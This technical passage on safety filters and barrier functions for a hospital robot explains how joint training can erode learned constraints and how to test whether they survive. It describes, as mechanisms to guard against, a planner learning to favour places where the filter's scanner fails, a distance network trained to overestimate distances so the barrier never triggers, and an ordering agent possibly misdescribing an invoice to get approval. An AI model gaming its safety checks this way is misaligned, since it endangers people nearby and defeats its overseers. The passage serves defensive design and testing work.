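The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\kappa$ is a positive number. (The general form allows other increasing functions of $h$ on the right that are zero when $h$ is zero.) $h$ can fall quickly when the system is far from danger, but it cannot fall at all when $h = 0$, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose that "drive" outputs an acceleration $a$ and the robot is heading straight for someone who is standing still. The robot is $D$ metres away, moves at speed $v$ and can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. It then needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop. To leave half a metre between robot and person, the designer sets

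$$h = D - 0.5 - \frac{v^2}{2}$$

The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $a$, so $h$ changes at rate $-v(1 + a)$. The barrier condition becomes

$$a \le \frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1$$

With $\kappa = 1$ and a speed of 1.0 metre per second, this gives:

| Distance to the person | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | −0.5 |
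| 1.0 m | 0 | −1.0 |

A *safety filter* leaves permitted actions unchanged and replaces any other action with the nearest permitted one. Even if training leads "drive" to output full acceleration constantly, the robot stays at least half a metre from the person.

The proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant. A robot that updates its action ten times a second moves up to 0.1 metres between updates, so it needs extra margin. The proof also assumes that the robot is safe when the filter starts to act. If someone steps out 0.8 metres ahead of the robot, $h$ is already −0.2, and full braking leaves only 0.3 metres between them.

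### Training planner and skills with barriers in place

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni et al., 2025) combines barrier functions with joint training for simulated traffic. Each vehicle's planner picks one of five skills: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lanes left or change lanes right. At each step, the skill computes steering and acceleration by solving a small optimisation problem. Keeping clear of other vehicles and staying on the road are hard constraints, while reaching the skill's target speed or heading is a soft one. A network supplies the problem's adjustable parameters.

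Updates alternate between the planner and this network. The planner learns from the traffic reward, which covers time, energy and collisions. The skills have their own reward for smooth driving in the middle of the lane, and the designer can mix in the planner's advantage. The tests used five traffic scenes, with 15 to 40 vehicles in training. These are the success rates:

| Scene | With barriers | Best comparison method | Road-edge barrier off half the time | Controller without barriers |
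|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 48% | 91% | 0% |
| Intersection | 97% | 73% | 80% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 85% | 60% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 99% | 75% | 55% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 11% | 92% | 0% |

Two of the comparison methods limit average cost, and neither exceeded 34% in any scene. The last column also involves a different type of controller, so the barriers may not account for the whole difference.

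Success means reaching the destination without crashing, leaving the road or running out of time. Ahmad and colleagues don't count violations separately, so the success rates are hard to interpret as a measure of the constraint. When the planner picked skills at random with every barrier in place, success at the bottleneck was only 65%. That rate doesn't show whether some barriers failed or many vehicles got stuck.

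The safety proof assumes that each constraint holds when it first applies, that some available action always satisfies all the barriers at once, and that the model of the vehicle's motion is correct. In the traffic tests, the barriers used a simple bicycle model while the simulator used a physics engine, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. The high success rates suggest that an approximate model can still be good enough.

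The skills also transferred well. Ahmad and colleagues trained them at the intersection and then trained new planners to use them in the merging and roundabout scenes. The success rate was 96% in both, compared with 99% for skills trained in the same scene.

Part of this constraint is learned. Training adjusts the function that replaces $\kappa h$, as well as the size and shape of the safety regions around vehicles, within fixed bounds. In the braking example, raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 4 would let the robot hold full speed until it was 1.25 metres from the person instead of 2, though it would still stay at least half a metre away. If training could also shrink the half metre, a reward for speed could weaken the limit itself. To prevent this, the designer should fix the size of the safety region or at least set a minimum for it.

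### What a skill learns behind a filter

A filter changes which proposals the reward favours. Suppose fixed code caps the robot's speed near people at 0.3 metres per second. Whether "drive" proposes to rush or to slow down, the robot passes at 0.3 and earns 0.80. The advantage of proposing to rush falls from 0.07 to zero, so training no longer actively removes the skill's tendency to slow down.

Passive drift continues, because the reward doesn't favour proposing the slow speed either. As "drive" learns to take ramps fast, it may therefore propose high speeds near people more often. On the ward, the robot would still pass people slowly until the filter failed or someone reused the skill without it.

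If the cap is looser than the skill's learned habit, joint training can still actively remove that habit, up to the cap. With a cap of 0.5 metres per second, the robot can cover the 3-metre stretch in 6 seconds instead of 10, which is worth 0.04 per person. Joint training would therefore push "drive" from 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second, and the robot would spend far more time at the code's speed limit.

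Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, warn that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it. They don't consider this a problem if the filter stays on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise require a post-posed shield to stay on, since the policy the agent learns can include unsafe choices.

### Training through the filter

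If the filter is differentiable, gradients can pass through it to the skill. In the braking example, suppose the robot is 1.5 metres from a person and "drive" proposes an acceleration of +0.3. The filter replaces this with −0.5, as it would a proposal of +0.2 or +0.4. Because small changes to the proposal don't change the executed action, the gradient is zero and the skill learns nothing about braking from this encounter. When the action has several components, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the safety boundary disappears. The skill could still learn to move its proposals along the boundary, but not back inside it.

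*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement, where the filter is inside the policy, with one where the filter is part of the environment. In the second case, the agent learns the value of its proposed actions from experience. All proposals that the filter maps to the same action earn the same reward, so a perfect value estimate is flat across them and gives no direction for improvement either. An imperfect estimate may have some slope there, which can help.

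Markgraf and colleagues prove that placing the filter inside or outside the policy gives identical updates if the policy samples its actions at random and the advantages come from estimates of each state's value. Deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in a given state, learn differently under the two arrangements. In simulation, the two arrangements performed similarly on a pendulum task, but with the filter inside the policy, several training runs failed to converge on three harder tasks: balancing a quadrotor, controlling a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. These results concern task reward, since the filter kept the executed actions safe in both arrangements.

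The usual remedy is to penalise the agent whenever the filter intervenes:

$$\text{penalty} = w\,(a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}})^2$$

With $w = 1$, the proposal of +0.3 has a penalty of 0.64, which falls to zero as the proposal approaches −0.5. For a skill that already had a constraint, each intervention would work like rehearsal, but only in the trigger states the robot visits.

When the filter is inside the policy, adding this penalty directly to the loss moves proposals only as far as the safety boundary. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second value estimate that predicts future penalties, which can move proposals well inside that boundary. When each task used the better of these two remedies, a filter inside the policy worked at least as well as a filter in the environment with a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

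Penalties can make the agent too cautious when the best route runs close to danger. In the obstacle task, they slightly lowered the reward of the agent with random actions. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only a shielded agent without penalties found the shortest path.

### Errors that become profitable

Joint training can also lead the robot to places where the filter is wrong. Suppose the robot's scanner misses half the people in a corridor with glass walls. The speed cap reduces the reward by 0.07 for every person the scanner detects, so the robot loses an average of 0.035 less per person in this corridor than in an equally busy one where the scanner detects everyone. The planner would learn to prefer the glass corridor, even though the reward has no term for the scanner. Errors in the model of the robot's motion can have the same effect, for example if a useful shortcut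 has a polished floor where the robot brakes worse than the model assumes.

A trainable distance estimate is even more dangerous. While the filter is braking in the example above, the executed acceleration is $\kappa h/v - 1$, which rises with the estimated distance $D$. At 1.0 metre per second and $\kappa = 1$, its slope with respect to $D$ is 1. If gradients pass through the filter, the gradient from a reward for speed doesn't reach the skill's proposal, but it does train the distance network to overestimate how far away people are. The barrier's code would be unchanged and $h$ would never appear negative. The engineer can prevent this by estimating distance with a separate network that the new training doesn't update.

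None of the studies in this section measured these effects, which follow from the formulas.

### Constraints that code can't express

According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the main downside of shields is that they need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. Barrier functions need a formula written in terms of quantities the robot can measure, such as speed and distance.

"Do not frighten the patient" has no such formula. The designer has to choose measurable substitutes, and they will leave something out. The barrier in the braking example prevents collisions but lets the robot drive at a person at full speed until it is 2 metres away. A speed cap would help, but a robot that waits silently behind a patient's chair obeys both rules and may still frighten the patient. If "drive" learned from careful operators to approach people from the front, that habit exists only in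 its weights, and joint training can remove it.

Fixed checks on tool calls have the same limit. Before the hospital's ordering agent pays an invoice, fixed code can check that a staff member has approved it, but not whether the agent described the invoice honestly when it asked for approval.

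## How can one test whether a jointly trained skill still keeps its constraint?

If a constraint exists only in a skill's weights, testing whether it survived joint training requires putting the skill in trigger states and measuring what it does. Someone who only watches the whole agent do its ordinary work could completely miss the loss of the constraint.

### What average return and ordinary episodes miss

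Average return can improve as the constraint disappears, because the hospital robot delivers faster if "drive" no longer slows down. If the reward doesn't depend on the constraint, average return can't show whether the constraint survives. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that fine-tuning a robot model on a benchmark may raise its score while making it less sensitive to the user's instructions. It introduces a separate test that gives the robot different instructions in the same or similar scenes.

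Ordinary episodes also contain too few of the states where the constraint might be broken. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They would have needed over 300,000 ordinary episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training took. When they tested 50 saved versions this way, 36 never fell, so the test couldn't rank those 36. A constraint that is broken equally rarely would take just as many ordinary episodes to test.

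The planner can also mask a skill's loss of its constraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing low-level skills on their own, because a planner may learn to work around their faults. If the new planner calls "stop" whenever someone is near, the robot commits no violations on the ward, even if the "drive" skill would now go too fast near people. The problem would appear only when another planner used the same skill.

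### A test procedure

1. Before training, save the original planner and skills, along with every network and piece of code between the sensors and the motors.
2. Define a violation that instruments can record, such as a speed above 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person.
3. Collect trigger states from old recordings and construct others in simulation, with children, wheelchair users and poor light. Keep these states out of the new training.
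4. Start the old and the new skill in each state with the same command. Record how often each breaks the limit and what probability each gives to the forbidden action.
5. Repeat this at regular checkpoints during training.
6. Record the commands that the new planner actually sends near people, and repeat the comparison with those.

The test states must be separate from the training states because a skill anchored to stored examples might slow down only in those examples. Some tests should also start with the robot approaching a person, for example from 4 metres away at full speed, so that it has to brake in time. A robot that starts at rest next to the person has little chance to rush.

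Wołczyk and colleagues used parts of this procedure to measure task skills. In *NetHack*, they tested the agent on two deeper levels, running 200 episodes on each from where the expert program had first entered the level. For the robot arm, they also calculated how likely the fine-tuned policy was to take the old policy's actions. Kadam and Parsa made a simpler comparison using OpenVLA. The fine-tuned model's outputs differed markedly from the original's on identical inputs, even though its accuracy on the training data had reached 100%. Such a difference is only a warning, because it doesn't show whether the robot has become more or less careful.

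Action probabilities can show that a skill is losing its constraint before any violation occurs. If the probability of rushing rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, a thousand trials of each version will probably show no more than a few violations, but the tenfold rise is visible in the network's output. During active removal, when violations stay rare for most of the training, this could give the engineer time to stop the training. However, these probabilities are for single steps, not whole manoeuvres, and some policies, including diffusion policies, don't provide them directly. For those policies, the engineer can compare the two versions' speeds.

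Testing with the new planner's commands matters because a skill can pass with old commands and fail with new ones, as can the version of "drive" that moves near people at 30% of the commanded speed. If the skill saved before joint training also fails with the new commands, it already had the fault.

### How many clean trials are enough?

A skill that breaks its limit with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

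$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small drug studies and uses it to plan how many patients to recruit. For the hospital robot, 3,000 trials without a violation support a violation rate of at most 0.1%, and a bound of 0.01% needs 30,000. Tests on real robots are usually far smaller. According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), researchers can often run only 10 to 60 trials per setting. Even 60 trials without a violation are consistent with a rate of about 5%.

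The bound also assumes that the instruments detect every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If the robot's speed log misses half of all violations, the upper bound on the violation rate after 3,000 trials with no recorded violations is 0.2% rather than 0.1%.

Independent trials are harder to get than they seem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, points out that each job in a continuous run depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind, so the analysis must either treat the run as the unit or account for the dependence. Suppose the hospital robot passes 3,000 people in 50 runs. If encounters within a run tend to go the same way, the data are closer to 50 independent trials than to 3,000, and the bound is about 6%.

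Testing repeatedly at checkpoints also makes it more likely that a skill will pass by chance. A skill with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation. If an engineer tests 20 checkpoints that all have this rate, with fresh trials for each, the chance that at least one shows no violations is 64%. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that bounds for a fixed number of trials aren't valid if the engineer stops as soon as the result looks good. The engineer could instead use about 6,000 trials per checkpoint, or choose a checkpoint first and then test it on new trials.

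Showing that the new skill is worse than the old one takes even more trials. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By a similar calculation, distinguishing violation rates of 0.1% and 0.2% takes about 23,500 trials per skill. Sequential tests, which let the engineer check results as they come in, can reduce the number of trials. The test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to measurements with more than two outcomes, such as the speed at which "drive" passes each person.

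### Starting in trigger states

Suppose that one delivery in 100 brings the robot close to the top of a staircase, and that the engineer wants to show that it fails to brake there in at most 0.01% of deliveries. Ordinary testing takes 30,000 clean deliveries. If every trial starts near the stairs, the skill only has to brake at least 99% of the time, because

$$\text{violations per delivery} = 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

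and 300 clean trials are enough to support that.

This calculation assumes that trigger states occur in one delivery in 100. If the new planner finds a shortcut past the stairs and takes it on one delivery in ten, the same 300 trials only support an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate per delivery. The engineer therefore has to measure how often trigger states occur under the new planner. The calculation also leaves out violations in states the engineer didn't identify as trigger states.

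The mix of test states matters as well. Suppose a tenth of the people on the ward are children, but half of the test states contain a child. If "drive" rushes past 20% of children and no adults, the test shows a violation rate of 10%, while the true rate on the ward is 2%. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

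Here $p(x_t)$ is how often starting state $x_t$ occurs in normal use, $q(x_t)$ is how often it occurs in the test, and $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A trial with a child gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which brings the estimate back to 2%. The correction works only if every state in which the skill can fail has some chance of appearing in the test. For example, reweighting can't estimate the failure rate with wheelchair users if the test included none.

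Uesato and colleagues also developed a way to find difficult starting states automatically. They trained a network on the failures of earlier, less reliable versions of the agent, then started their tests from states where the network predicted failure. For the typical humanoid, this found a fall after about 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The method assumes that the earlier versions fail in ways related to the final one. Joint training may reverse the order of reliability, because the early versions of "drive" are the most likely to keep the constraint. An engineer might then have to make a less reliable version on purpose, for example by training a copy to rush, and use its failures to choose the test states.

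### Is it the planner or the skill?

Once the whole agent breaks the limit more often, the saved copies allow the engineer to swap one part at a time. The numbers below are invented. Every trial starts with the robot approaching a person, and each figure is the share of trials in which it passes too fast:

| | Old skills | New skills |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| New planner | 0.9% | 11.0% |

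The violation rate has risen by 10.9 percentage points. The new skills alone account for 2.9 points and the new planner alone for 0.8. The remaining 7.2 points appear only when the two are combined. This could happen if joint training weakened the constraint most at high commanded speeds, which the old planner rarely requested and the new one requests most of the time. An engineer who tested the new skills only with the old planner would estimate the violation rate at 3% and miss most of the increase. Restoring the old skills while keeping the new planner lowers the rate by 10.1 points.

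Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, made a similar swap with a language-model agent. One model, the Engineer, writes a program that guides a second model, the Solver, through household tasks in a text-based simulation. When they trained the two in alternating phases, success rose from 83.0% to 90.5% and then fell to 31.5%. To find out why, they tested two saved versions of the Solver with and without the same saved program:

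| | No program | Saved program |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Solver | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later Solver | 48.0% | 31.0% |

With the saved program, success fell by 47.5 points. The Solver's own decline accounts for 34.5 points, and a worse fit between Solver and program accounts for the other 13. In one task, the later Solver cleaned a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns without the program. With the program, it used all 50 turns without finishing, because the program didn't detect that the sponge was clean and kept returning the Solver to the cleaning step. These figures measure task success and don't test whether a constraint held.

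Poor fit can make a test of a constraint misleading in the same way. If joint training has changed what a command vector means, the old planner's commands may make the new "drive" skill swerve or stand still. Results for mixed pairs are easiest to interpret when the interface is an index or a text command with a fixed meaning.

### When the skill no longer moves well

A change in the violation rate may reflect a change in ability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen language models on ordinary data using LoRA, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some of the models answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these answers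 unsafe even though they were useless. These models had lost the ability to write a coherent answer, and the measurement made this look like a loss of safety.

The safety results also depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by performance on the new task and report how coherent the answers are as well as how safe. They studied only language models trained with LoRA, none of which had a planner.

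A robot policy can also look safe because it has low ability. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests robot models on pairs of scenes that require the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. It records separately whether the robot approaches the object, reaches the point just before harm, and finishes the task. On the socket task, a model called NORA finished slightly less often than one called VLA-Adapter, in 34% of trials compared with 36%. But NORA was clumsier rather than safer, since it reached the point just before harm in 62% of trials, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter.

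Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the robot model π0 on safe demonstrations and tested it on a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matching unsafe ones. When the training data also included demonstrations of refusal, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the unsafe ones. The similar success on safe tasks shows that the robot had not simply become unable to move. The experiment didn't start from a model with a known constraint, so it doesn't measure whether fine-tuning removed one.

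For "drive", the matching scene is the same corridor without the person. Suppose joint training has damaged the skill's control of the wheels, and the robot now moves at 0.25 metres per second in both scenes. It never breaks the speed limit, but it no longer slows down for people, and if further training restores its speed, it could start passing them too fast. Another damaged version might brake for every person but briefly exceed the limit of 0.5 metres per second. Its violation count would be high even though the skill still responds to people. To tell these cases apart, the engineer should report the speed in both scenes and how often the robot reaches the end of the corridor.

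### The missing experiment

To compare ways of protecting a constraint, researchers would need to start from one skill library whose constraint they have measured and train copies of it on the same new task. They would freeze the skills in one group of copies, use adapters in a second, use anchors in a third, and train the fourth fully jointly, with several random seeds for each group. Existing comparisons of frozen and jointly trained skills report only task performance.

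Researchers need to compare methods at equal task reward, because a method can preserve the constraint simply by learning nothing. They could save each agent when it first reaches, for example, 80%, 90% and 95% of the best reward, and compare violation rates at each level. If the agent with frozen skills never reaches 95%, freezing has limited the reward it can reach. Researchers would also need to vary the strength of each anchor and the size of each adapter, because the result might otherwise depend on one poorly chosen setting.

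Training on three versions of the new task would separate the mechanisms. In the first, breaking the constraint earns reward. In the second, the robot meets states that trigger the constraint, but the reward is the same whether or not it complies. In the third, it never meets those states, so any increase in violations after training can only come from passive drift. Comparing these results with those from skills trained under a fixed planner would show how much the planner's learning adds.

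Most of the testing would have to take place in simulation, because running 23,500 ten-second trials for each of five seeds of each of four methods would take 54 days of continuous robot time. Running more trials on each agent can't make up for training too few agents, since two training runs of the same method may end with very different violation rates.

Wu and colleagues ran a comparison with part of this structure, if the Engineer counts as the planner and the Solver as the skill. Success was 80.5% when they trained only the planner, 90.5% when they trained only the skill under a frozen planner, and 97.0% with their full joint method. Plain joint training, without the features they added to coordinate the two models, gave 88.5%. If they had also tested the same saved versions on a rule that the Solver demonstrably followed at the start, they would have directly measured how well a constraint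 holds under a frozen planner and under joint training.
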